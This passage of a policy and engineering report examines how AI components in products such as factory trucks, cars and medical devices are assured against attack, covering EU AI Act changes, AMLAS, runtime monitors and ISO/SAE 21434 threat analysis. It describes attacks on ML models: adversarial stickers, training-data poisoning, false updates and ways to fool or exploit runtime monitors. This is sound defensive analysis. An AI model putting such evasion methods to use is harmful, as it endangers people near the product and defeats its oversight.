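*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) attempts to count the security problems in generic AI guidance. Five researchers read NIST's framework, an AI risk toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, and ALTAI, a self-assessment list for trustworthy AI from an EU expert group, line by line. They looked for recommendations that could weaken security if a company followed them exactly as written.

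Each researcher first worked alone, and the team then dropped the concerns it couldn't agree on. It rated the rest for probability, from 1 to 5, and severity, from 1 to 4. Four industry experts reviewed a subset, chosen mainly from the concerns with the worst ratings, and each concern in it was kept if at least three of them accepted it.

The researchers report 136 concerns, most of them about vague or missing instructions. NIST's framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them. The UK toolkit suggests that companies map their data flows but doesn't require it. ALTAI calls for "state-of-the-art" data protection but doesn't say what that means. These examples are fair and fit Bisconti and Galisai's argument about thresholds.

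The scores are much less reliable. The paper's headline measure is a "compliance-security gap", which it describes as the share of high-risk concerns that a framework leaves unaddressed. The formula actually divides the number of concerns rated high or extremely high by the number of all concerns. Nobody checked whether any company had dealt with any of them. The reported percentages don't match the paper's own counts either:

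| Framework | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share from these counts | Reported "gap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69.23%, or 56.41% later in the paper |
| UK toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80.00% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75.00% |

The corrected counts for the three frameworks are almost equal, so they no longer support the paper's ranking. The paper also swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI in one of its tables.

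Even with better arithmetic, the audit wouldn't be evidence for sector rules. Longer documents contain more sentences to object to, and, as the researchers acknowledge, none of these three was written as a security standard. The researchers also didn't audit any sector standard in the same way. Someone who searched the truck standard for unmentioned attackers might find many there too.

### Two lists in the AI Act

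The EU's recent AI Act relies on generic rules for some products and mainly on sector rules for others. It classes an AI component as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment under certain EU product laws, which Annex I lists in two sections. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, the Act's requirements apply directly, alongside the product's own law. For products in Section B, such as cars, aircraft and trains, most of the Act doesn't apply directly, and EU institutions are supposed to put corresponding requirements into each industry's own rules.

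The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026. Article 15 of the AI Act no longer applies to machines, but the Act's test for high-risk systems still does, along with a provision on real-world trials and some articles on amending and reviewing laws. The truck's main law will be the Machinery Regulation, which takes effect on 20 January 2027 and has its own requirements on software and cybersecurity.

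The same amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The truck's person detector qualifies on both grounds, while a model that only reads pallet labels probably qualifies on neither. This test suits accidents better than attacks, because a label reader whose failure can't hurt anyone may still give an attacker a way into the truck's computer.

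To replace the requirements that machinery lost, the Commission must adopt a delegated act, a detailed rule made under powers granted by a law and subject to veto by Parliament or the Council. The act must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 15. It must also cover quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own requirements start to apply to products in Section A. On paper, then, the move creates no period in which machinery such as a truck has weaker protection than a Section A product such as a lift.

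The list for the delegated act omits one useful duty. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's maker the information and technical access needed to comply. Suppliers of some free, open-source components are exempt. Article 25 no longer applies to machinery, so unless the Commission finds another way to include the duty, a truck maker may have to negotiate for evidence that a lift maker can demand by law. That could make it harder to find out whether someone tampered with the training data.

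The European Parliament and Council created a different way to limit overlaps for the eleven product laws still in Section A. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the AI Act's requirements it will limit because a product law already gives equal or better protection. It may limit them only if overall protection doesn't fall. A high-risk system that meets the relevant requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15. Makers of medical devices can't use this rule, because the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover their products.

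### The case for relying on sector law

The version that members of the European Parliament adopted in March 2026 went further and would have moved every law in Section A to Section B (the Portuguese institute IPN, *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, 2026). Member states' governments, in the Council, wanted to keep both sets of requirements, and their position prevailed for medical devices, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. The final text passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*).

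Supporters of the move mainly want to avoid doing the same work twice. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of a company that makes software for detecting cancer in tissue samples. Device law already requires the company to show that the software is clinically valid, monitor it after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. MedTech Europe argues that a separate procedure for the AI component would repeat this work without adding any meaningful check for patients. It makes the same point about glucose monitors, where the risk to the patient can't be separated from the device.

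Extra paperwork is hardest on small firms because they have fewer sales to spread the cost over. Europe has more than 38,000 medical technology companies, according to the Commission's proposal to revise the device rules, published by the Council of the EU. About 90% are small or medium-sized, and most of those have fewer than 50 employees.

The AI Act requires makers of Section A products to follow the assessment procedure in their own product law, with the AI requirements included in it. Makers can also add the AI paperwork to their existing quality system. This weakens the complaint about a separate procedure, but the assessment still takes more work, and the need for an assessor competent in AI may be a bottleneck.

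Some of the extra work the AI Act requires isn't duplication. A company can show that its cancer software is clinically valid without checking whether someone poisoned the training data. The European Parliament and Council justify the Act's requirements on the grounds that they address risks specific to AI, including attacks by outsiders, and so complement product law. If that is right, the savings should come from shared paperwork and a single assessor, not from dropping the requirements.

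### The case against

The main worry is that products will leave the AI Act before their own laws are ready for them. *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), by the non-profit Health Action International, argues against moving medical devices to Section B. It warns that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful obligations that go with it, leaving "a serious regulatory gap". It doesn't accept that copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would solve the problem. *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), a press release from Germany's association of TÜV testing companies, also warns against taking devices out of the AI Act. The association's members have a commercial interest here because they sell testing and certification, just as MedTech Europe's members have an interest in less of it.

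For machinery, the fixed deadline and the promise of consistent protection answer much of this objection, provided the Commission keeps to both. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis from a French occupational risk body, concludes that lawmakers meant to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but that the effect depends on what the delegated act contains. The act could also be late. Slow progress on AI standards is one reason lawmakers postponed the AI Act's requirements for products from 2027 to 2028. If the Commission misses its deadline, lifts will have binding requirements on attacks against AI models from August 2028, while factory trucks will have none specific to AI.

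Even if the act arrives on time, it may change little at first. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can use the official standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the new requirements. The truck's maker might therefore produce much the same evidence as before the move, which would limit both the harm and the savings. Bisconti and Galisai expect sector profiles to provide thresholds that fit the product, but that advantage will come only once somebody writes the profiles.

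Protection could also become uneven across industries. Lawmakers gave the Commission a deadline for machinery and told it to ensure a consistent level of protection. For aircraft, they told it only to take the AI Act's requirements into account whenever it writes new rules. The same person detector could therefore fall under three different sets of rules in a lift, a factory truck and an airport vehicle, even though an attacker could fool it in all three with the same printed pattern.

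Staying under the AI Act also has a drawback, because it can give makers a reason to leave a weak model alone. If a maker starts selling a type of product before August 2028, it can keep selling new units of that type without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. This spares makers from reworking old products, but a maker who wants to retrain a detector against a newly discovered attack would first have to determine whether retraining counts as a significant change.

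The dispute over medical devices isn't settled. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would make device law the main framework for AI in devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*, in Pharmazeutische Zeitung, reports that the European Parliament's health committee has since adopted its position on the wider reform. Even a commentator who favours the shift told Medical Device Network (2026) that a "disorderly transition" would precede any benefits. If lawmakers move devices to Section B before August 2028, Article 15 may never apply directly to most of them.

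## How could sector-specific assurance reduce vulnerabilities?

Whichever law applies, a product's maker has to translate the dangers posed by the whole product into requirements that engineers can test on the model inside it, such as how often the model must detect a person in an image. This work can also make the product harder to attack if the people doing it consider attackers.

### From a hazard to a number

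One established method is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides it into six stages. AMLAS isn't specific to one industry, but it starts from safety requirements that an industry's engineers and rules supply, so developers can use it to apply sector-specific thresholds to the model.

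*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies AMLAS to an imagined self-driving car that has to obey stop signs. In Stage 1, engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, for example by comparison with a careful human driver. They divide that number by the number of stop signs the car passes in 1,000 miles to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera takes many pictures of each sign as the car approaches, so the engineers also work out how many of those pictures the model has to get right. The car's top speed and its braking on a bad road determine how early the model must find the sign.

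The resulting requirement is that the model must detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of pictures taken within 80 metres of the sign. Two more requirements cover other ways to cause a crash. The chance of a false detection must be below 1% in each picture, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. The model must also place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, because a sign on an exit road doesn't apply to cars that stay on the motorway.

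Stage 2 translates these requirements into measures that suit a model. Developers often score object detectors by mean average precision, a single number that reflects missed objects, false detections and inaccurately located detections. Paterson and colleagues require a score of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, sign damage and partial obstruction. The maker then has to show that a model with this score meets the three original requirements. This is the weakest step, and Paterson and colleagues count the choice of precise measures among their open questions.

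Everything after Stage 1 depends on the requirements that Stage 1 takes as input. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated vehicle, similar to the factory truck, that delivers goods while avoiding an obstacle and several danger zones. A structured hazard study found that about 20 time steps inside the zones would put the load at substantial risk, so 20 became the limit. Imrie and colleagues note that AMLAS assumes such requirements are correct and leaves the evidence for them to the wider safety case. If the people who did the hazard study never considered an attacker, the later stages won't correct the omission. That is a reason to analyse the whole system before the AI component, as the British safety consultancy Adelard recommends to the UK's nuclear regulator in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies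 and AI framework* (2026).

### From data to deployment

In Stage 3, the maker checks that the training and test data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the stop-sign example, the pictures come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove signs that British roads don't have. It also finds too few pictures of heavy rain and adds artificial ones. In Stage 4, developers train many candidate models, choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections, and record their reasons.

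In Stage 5, independent testers check the model on pictures that the developers have never seen, with more than the usual share of hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. They may also try to prove mathematically that small changes to a picture can't change the model's answer, although such proofs don't yet work for many of the large networks that industry uses. In Stage 6, the maker installs the model on the product's own computer and tests it again, because the maker may have to compress the model to fit, which can make it less accurate.

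In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues say they believe they were the first outside the York team to apply the whole method. They built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator, and published its code and the complete safety case for its AI component. Although they kept the driving conditions as simple as they could, the safety case still needed 34 pieces of evidence.

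None of the 34 deals with attackers. Borg and colleagues left security out because they were working with ISO 21448, a car safety standard that covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks. Their careful and unusually open work shows that a maker can finish every stage of AMLAS without learning anything about how easily someone could fool the model.

### Where threat analysis enters

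AMLAS (Hawkins et al.) lets makers include a security requirement only if it affects how safety-critical the model's output is. That limit is sensible for a safety method, but a relevant security requirement will be left out if nobody notices its effect on safety.

The rest of the method is about accidents. "Robustness" in AMLAS means coping with inputs that differ somewhat from the training data, for example because of a flooded road or a failing sensor. Paterson and colleagues want testers to have an "adversarial mindset", but they mean looking for hard but realistic cases such as fog. Stage 6 of the 2021 guidance does mention attackers, listing "adversarial behaviours" beside sensor noise as a possible source of faulty input. The maker has to record such inputs and design the product to cope with them, but the guidance offers no method for finding them.

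The data checks in Stage 3 have the same gap. Suppose an attacker has tampered with ten of the 100,000 pictures used to train the truck's detector. An expert who checks 1,000 pictures at random has less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing any of the altered ones. Random checks work well for finding a careless labeller, who makes mistakes throughout the data, but they are likely to miss an attacker who needs to alter only a few pictures.

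Threat analysis therefore has to start alongside the hazard study, before Stage 1, and continue through every stage. The right-hand column below lists questions that the truck's maker could add to those in AMLAS.

| Stage | What AMLAS asks | What threat analysis adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | What harm can a missed person lead to? | Who could cause a miss on purpose, and from where? |
| 2. Requirements | How often may the model miss people in dust or poor light? | How often may it miss someone who is trying to fool it? |
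| 3. Data | Do the pictures cover the hall and its workers? | Who could add or relabel pictures? |
| 4. Training | Why did the maker choose this model? | Where did the starting model and the software libraries come from? |
| 5. Verification | Does it work on hard pictures that developers never saw? | Does it work against a tester who keeps adjusting the picture? |
| 6. Deployment | Does it work on the truck's own computer? | Who could replace it or send it false pictures? |

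The Stage 4 question is easy to overlook. Paterson and colleagues suggest saving computation by starting from a network that somebody has already trained for an autonomous truck. They justify this by the similarity of the driving, which is a good reason to expect accuracy but doesn't show that the network is free of tampering.

*SecMLOps* (2026) describes who might do the threat analysis, using a pedestrian detector as its example. A security engineer leads the sessions, the system's architect maps how data moves through it, and a data scientist identifies weaknesses specific to machine learning. The team then checks each part of the system against STRIDE, a checklist of six threats: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have). For one part, the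 team rated spoofing and tampering high, denial of service medium and the rest low.

A checklist like this doesn't show which attacks could hurt someone, so the team still has to connect the results to the hazard study. The 2025 version of AMLAS Stage 6 is a convenient place to do that, because the maker writes down every assumption the model's safety depends on, such as the type of camera and the software libraries. A security engineer could go through these assumptions and ask who could make each one false.

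Security frameworks can leave their users to work out what a failure would do to people near the product. *AI Security Assurance* (Shukla, Wen and Katt, 2025) proposes a framework of this kind for AI in any industry. It starts from general aims such as confidentiality and integrity, and includes threat modelling, penetration tests and adversarial tests. Shukla and colleagues describe it as conceptual and have not yet tried it on a real system. A maker who wants to analyse both security and harm to people will have to combine the two analyses, and mistakes are most likely where they join.

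### Restricting the product

Some safety measures could improve security even if they weren't designed with attackers in mind. The simplest is to limit the conditions in which the product may operate, which can leave fewer flaws that attackers can exploit. For example, if a truck operates only in a locked hall, a stranger can't stand in front of its camera with a printed pattern to fool it.

Narrower conditions also allow more thorough testing. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model that must recognise 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. The same task indoors, under constant light, would have only 344. Testers could cover all of those and use the time saved to try attacks on the model.

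This works only if an attacker can't get around the restriction. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that is allowed to drive itself only in daylight and returns control to the driver when a sensor detects low light. A lamp pointed at that sensor could keep the car driving itself in the dark. Restrictions on the surroundings also do little against an employee who is allowed into the hall, and nothing against someone who attacks through the truck's radio link.

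The maker can also reduce the harm from each flaw by limiting what the model can command. Suppose the truck's camera model can slow the truck but can't speed it up or release the brakes. Someone who fools the model can then make the truck stop for no reason or fail to slow down, and a separate speed limit reduces the damage in the second case. This limit has to be somewhere an intruder can't reach. If it is just a setting on the model's computer, whoever takes over that computer can change it.

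AMLAS (Hawkins et al.) gives makers a practical reason to limit the model in this way, because it allows them to set lighter requirements for a model if a component without machine learning backs it up. Giving the model less power can therefore mean less paperwork, so even a maker who cares little about security may do it.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor can also reduce the harm from each flaw. It is a separate mechanism that checks the model during use and triggers a safe response. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe three kinds in argument templates written for Britain's defence research laboratory. An environment guard checks whether the surroundings resemble those in the model's training data. A health guard checks the model itself, for example by changing the input slightly and treating the answer as unreliable if it changes. A behaviour guard checks whether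 the output stays within permitted limits. If a guard detects a problem, conventional software slows the product, corrects its course or stops it.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a behaviour guard in a driving simulator. Their rule required the model, once it had identified a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead, to keep detecting that person with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of pictures. In 100 difficult runs, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the model failed 31 times without warning. The guard caught 29 of these failures and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs.

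The 29 catches are weaker evidence than they seem, because Yang and Wang counted failures using the same rule that the monitor checks. In both failures the monitor missed, the model had confidently mistaken a pedestrian for something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that the model must never call a real pedestrian a statue, but a monitor on the road can't apply that rule unless it can identify real pedestrians independently of the model.

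An attacker would aim for this kind of failure. If a pedestrian wears a pattern that hides them from the model from the start, the model never detects them and the monitor has nothing to track. Yang and Wang tested weather, glare and obstruction, so their results don't show how well the monitor would work against an attacker.

False alarms matter too. Yang and Wang calculate that, with no false alarms in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, a truck that meets people 10,000 times a year could make 360 needless stops, and factory staff might be tempted to switch the monitor off.

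Monitors also give attackers a new target. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that an attacker could design inputs that push a guard's confidence measure out of its allowed range. The product then slows down or stops as designed, so the attacker can disrupt it without breaking in. The monitor that Yang and Wang describe reads data from the same internal network as the model, so an intruder on that network could deceive both. Yang and Wang also suggest retraining the model on the cases that trigger the monitor. An attacker could then trigger it on purpose to choose some of the next version's training data.

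Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving a guard a different kind of input than the model gets, and its own computer, so that the two are less likely to fail together. Both measures should help against attackers as well as accidents. However, the templates do not cover attackers, and they list the lack of a threat model as an important problem beyond their scope.

### The factory truck in numbers

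The truck's laser scanner is a second channel, meaning an independent way to detect the same person. The figures below are invented to illustrate what it adds. Suppose the camera model misses a person in 1 of 1,000 encounters, the scanner misses one in 1 of 10,000, and the truck stops if either of them detects someone. If the misses are independent, both fail in

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 of 10 million encounters.

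With 10,000 encounters a year, the truck completely fails to detect someone about once every 1,000 years. This doesn't always cause a collision, since the person may step aside.

| Situation | Chance that both fail in one encounter | Complete misses by one truck |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 1 in 10 million | One in 1,000 years |
| 1% of camera misses have a cause that also defeats the scanner, such as thick dust | About 1 in 100,000 | About one in 10 years |
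| An attacker blinds the camera all year | 1 in 10,000 | One a year |
| An attacker controls a computer that both channels share | Certain | Every encounter |

If the truck runs for 5,000 hours a year, the top row is equivalent to one complete miss every five million hours, well within performance level d's limit of one per million hours. With the camera blinded, the rate rises to one every 5,000 hours, which is too high even for the much less demanding level b.

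In the third row, where the camera is blinded, the scanner still reduces the encounters in which the truck misses people from all 10,000 to one. A second channel can therefore greatly reduce the harm from an attack on the first, but it doesn't protect against an attack on something both channels share, such as the computer that reads them, its power supply or the update channel.

Taking several pictures with one camera is a much weaker kind of redundancy. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that takes successive pictures and decides by majority vote whether a pedestrian is present. If the model is right in 80% of pictures and its errors are independent, a vote over five pictures is wrong about 6% of the time. But someone wearing a pattern that fools the model wears it in all five pictures, so the vote may be wrong every time.

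The maker would find it difficult to add the chance of an attack to the calculation. Suppose an intruder who takes over the shared computer causes just one complete miss. For attacks to add no more misses than accidents do, the chance of such a takeover must be below 1 in 1,000 per truck per year, and it is hard to see what evidence could support a number like that.

Rates of accidental failure predict future failures well if next year's conditions resemble this year's, but attackers choose when to attack and respond to defences. If the maker adds a better scanner, the brakes don't wear out faster, but an attacker who can't defeat the scanner may well target the shared computer instead. Because attackers adapt, much of the research reviewed in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) uses game theory to model an attack as a conflict between an attacker and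 a defender.

Past experience is also weaker evidence about attacks than about accidental failures. Ten years without a brake failure is good evidence that the brakes rarely fail, but the absence of attacks may mean only that nobody has tried. The risk can then jump as soon as someone publishes a method that works.

In a fleet of 1,000 such trucks, accidental complete misses would happen about once a year, each on a different truck, but someone who controls the maker's update server could disable detection on all 1,000 in one afternoon.

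### Studying one industry's attackers

Even if nobody can reliably quantify attacks, the maker can find out who might attack and how. This should mainly reduce flaws, because designers can close the most likely routes of attack before they sell the product. Knowledge of the specific industry should help most with identifying attackers and their methods. Academic studies are a poor substitute for that knowledge because they usually test attacks in a laboratory under unrealistic assumptions about the attacker, according to Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI*, a literature review.

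*FRAME* (2025) is a method for assessing the risk of attacks on machine learning based on the attacker's skills and resources, how the owner has deployed the system, and the damage an attack would do. Its premise is that ordinary security assessments weren't designed for attacks on models, while most research on such attacks ignores the conditions of real use. In *Principles for the security of machine learning*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise advises owners to work out the consequences of an attack on their own application and choose defences in proportion. Carmakers already score attacks by feasibility.

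For the truck, an analyst might consider an angry employee who can enter the hall and print an adversarial pattern but can't change the software. A criminal gang seeking a ransom has no reason to make a truck hit anyone. It would rather stop every truck in the factory, so it would probably attack the update server rather than the camera. A maker that had read only research on adversarial patterns might spend its whole budget defending against the employee.

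The analysis can be wrong, and it goes out of date. Estimates of the skill an attack requires go out of date especially quickly, because AI tools like the one that found flaws in consumer robots can lower it. A maker that dismissed an attack in 2024 because it needed an expert should look at it again. A list of known attackers can also make designers too confident that no one else is a threat.

### Outside review before sale

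An outside reviewer could also reduce the number of flaws. The truck's maker has deadlines and may be tempted to leave a missing signature check until the next version. A reviewer who can withhold approval discourages that delay. The prospect of a review may prevent as many flaws as the review itself, because it encourages the maker to look for problems first.

Sector-specific assurance can reduce vulnerabilities only if the reviewer asks about attackers, knows enough about AI to judge the answers, and has access to the product as well as the paperwork. If the reviewer checks only that the safety case is complete, a case like SMIRK's would pass with no security evidence in it.

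The maker also has to sell the version that the reviewer saw. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that if a product relies on another company's language model, that company may make changes to the model that the product maker can't control. The approval then describes an earlier version of the product. The truck's person detector avoids this problem as long as its maker keeps the model on the truck and controls its updates.

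### Duties to disclose and repair

No review will find every flaw, so sector rules can also require makers to accept reports of vulnerabilities, tell customers or authorities about them, and supply repairs. These requirements reduce risk by speeding up repairs. If the daily chance of an attack stays the same, repairing a flaw in a week instead of a year cuts the risk from it by 98%.

A good safety case records which claims depend on which evidence, so when someone reports a flaw, the maker can look up which claims no longer hold. Paterson and colleagues give an example from an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, which is in clinical trials and in use. The tool sometimes detected a cancer correctly but marked too little of the affected tissue. Nobody had foreseen this hazard at the design stage, and discovering it led the team to revisit its hazard analysis. A maker could handle a security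 researcher's report in the same way, although this hazard didn't come from an attack.

The safety case can also slow the repair. Hawkins and colleagues require makers to repeat Stage 6 whenever they update the model. The monitors may need work too, since Bloomfield and colleagues note that a guard that relies on the model's own learned confidence score needs recalibrating after any change to the model. A maker can prepare for this by automating the tests and keeping the model separate from the surrounding software, so that a repair to the radio link doesn't require rechecking the evidence about the camera.

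Disclosing a flaw also tells attackers about it. If the maker publishes the details before a repair is ready, the daily chance of an attack may rise faster than the number of days the trucks are vulnerable falls. A duty that applies only to the maker ends when the repair is available, but the trucks stay vulnerable until the factory installs it, which may mean taking them out of service during a busy week.

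## How is AI in cars assured against attack?

The main standards for car safety and security divide the work by the cause of the harm. Suppose a car fails to stop at a stop sign. If a loose cable cut off the camera, the problem falls under ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in a car's electronics and software. If the camera and its software worked as built but couldn't detect the sign in low sun, it falls under ISO 21448, which covers functions that are inadequate even when nothing has broken. If an intruder switched the camera off through the car's network, it falls under ISO/SAE 21434, which covers vehicle cybersecurity.

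| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electronics and software | Voluntary |
| ISO 21448 | Functions that work as built but are inadequate, and foreseeable misuse | Voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors by AI models in cars | Voluntary |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks on a car's electronics and software | Voluntary |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for a self-driving vehicle | Voluntary |
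| UN Regulation 155 | How the maker manages security, and the security of each type of car | Binding in countries that apply it |
| UN Regulation 156 | How the maker manages software updates | Binding in countries that apply it |

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the only one of the seven written specifically for AI. It adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to trained models, and leaves the hazard analysis to those two standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that a maker may need two or all three, depending on the function. Its example is a model that estimates how much charge is left in a battery, which needs ISO 26262 for the surrounding electronics and ISO/PAS 8800 for the model. A camera model also needs ISO 21448, because cameras have limits even when they work correctly.

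### Grading the danger

ISO 26262 has its own integrity levels, from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers rate how severe the injuries could be (up to 3), how likely the driving situation is (up to 4) and how hard it would be for the driver to avoid harm (up to 3). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that converts these ratings into a level. The conversion amounts to adding the ratings. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

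The rating for how common a driving situation is suits accidents better than attacks. A fatal crash that the driver can't avoid gets level D if it could happen in everyday traffic, but only level A if it needs a very rare situation. The low rating is wrong if an attacker can create that situation, for example by putting a strange object on the road.

A low safety grade can also draw attention away from a part that matters. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm analyse a model that helps decide whether a road is suitable for hands-off driving. Their ISO 26262 analysis assigned this function no safety level because the driver remains responsible for the car. But if the model wrongly approves a road, the driver may let go of the wheel when the car still needs steering, and their ISO 21448 analysis found that the injuries could be life-threatening. An attacker could cause the same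 mistake on purpose, and a maker that concentrates its security work on parts with high safety grades might never check this model.

### Requirements for one detector

The stop-sign detector from the York team's AMLAS example is also a worked example for ISO/PAS 8800. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) derives the same requirements, including correct detection in 95% of pictures taken within 80 metres of a sign.

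The detector must meet its accuracy threshold across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every one that can occur. If all of them can occur, showing each of the 43 kinds of sign once in each combination would take about 74,000 pictures. The team had about 52,000 pictures before it added artificial ones.

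None of these conditions is an attack. Obstruction and damage are the most similar to one, but a model that recognizes a sign when leaves cover a tenth of it may still fail when a sticker designed to cause an error covers the same tenth.

The 95% requirement also allows errors that an attacker could concentrate on one sign. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers the last 80 metres before a sign in just under six seconds. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes about 170 in that time, so the detector can miss the sign in about nine of them and still meet the requirement. A few misses per sign are harmless, but a detector that sees 19 signs perfectly and misses the twentieth in every picture also scores 95%. Hawkins starts from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, so a careful maker would notice if this happened by accident. An attacker who puts a sticker on one sign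 causes the same pattern of errors, and test drives past ordinary signs won't reveal it.

Some self-driving systems are "end-to-end", meaning that one model goes from sensor data to driving decisions, so there is no separate detector to test. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) think the safety of such systems is difficult to justify by standards alone, because validated standards for them are lacking. The maker can still test whether the car stops at a stop sign, but it can't easily set a requirement for how often the model recognises the sign.

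### A threat analysis, step by step

The same detector can go through the threat analysis in ISO/SAE 21434. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) lists its seven activities: identify assets, identify threat scenarios, rate impact, analyse attack paths, rate feasibility, determine risk and decide on treatment. The ratings below are illustrative unless attributed to a named source.

An asset is anything of value that an attack could compromise. Here the asset is the detector's output, and its integrity must be protected, meaning that the output is correct and nobody has tampered with it. The analysts then write a damage scenario, which describes the harm to a road user. In this one, the car enters a junction without stopping and hits a cyclist. They rate the scenario's impact on safety, money, operation and privacy separately, on four levels from negligible to severe. This scenario rates as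 severe for safety and negligible for privacy.

A threat scenario describes how someone could cause that damage, in this case by making the detector report that there is no sign. The analysts list the attack paths that would achieve this and rate each one's feasibility on a four-level scale from very low to high.

| Attack path | What helps the attacker | What stands in the way | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
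| Put a sticker on the sign | Signs stand unguarded, and a printer is enough | The attacker has to fool a model they can't inspect | Medium |
| Poison the training pictures | The maker may use pictures from outside | Checks on the data | High |
| Send the car a false update | One success may reach many cars | The signature check | Low |

The standard doesn't prescribe how to rate feasibility. One of its three example methods adds up scores for the time an attack takes and the expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment it needs. For the sticker, the opportunity and equipment are easy to get, but knowledge of the product is not, and stickers designed without it mostly failed when Wang and colleagues tried them on production cars. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the feasibility of a similar attack, a sticker on another vehicle, as medium because the attacker has to get physically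 close. That seems a weak reason, since getting close is easy on a public road. The secrecy of the model is a better reason, and it might justify a rating of low.

The analysts then combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes a table that assigns 5 to the worst impact with high feasibility and lower values as either rating falls. If the sticker's impact is severe, its risk value is 4 with medium feasibility and 3 with low feasibility. Disagreement about one factor can therefore change how urgent the problem looks.

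If several paths lead to the same result, the standard suggests using the most feasible one. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the feasibility of poisoning as high, so the whole threat scenario gets a value of 5. Making the detector immune to stickers would not lower that value. This is sensible, because an attacker can also choose the easiest path. But the result then depends heavily on the poisoning rating, and a maker that takes all its own pictures could justify a lower one.

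Finally, the maker decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or retain it. It could avoid the risk by removing the function, or reduce it by comparing the detector's output with a map of known stop signs. The map would counter most sticker attacks but wouldn't help with a temporary sign at roadworks. If the maker retains a risk because it assumes that nobody outside the company knows the model, it must record that assumption as a "cybersecurity claim". It can then watch for news that the assumption no longer holds, such as a published attack on its cars.

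### What the threat analysis leaves out

If analysts rate one fatal crash as severe, the top of the impact scale, they have no higher rating for a false update that causes the same crash in 100,000 cars. A carmaker that ranks its work by risk value alone could therefore treat a sticker attack at one junction as more urgent than a flaw in the update channel, because the sticker attack is easier to carry out.

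ISO/SAE 21434 also leaves some attack paths out of scope. *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), the text of the standard, says that analysts may consider systems outside the vehicle, such as the maker's servers, but excludes these systems from its scope. Poisoning happens on computers like these, long before the model reaches a car. According to a comparison by the security company NCC Group (2025), the British specification PAS 11281 covers the wider network of connected cars and services, but deals only with threats to safety.

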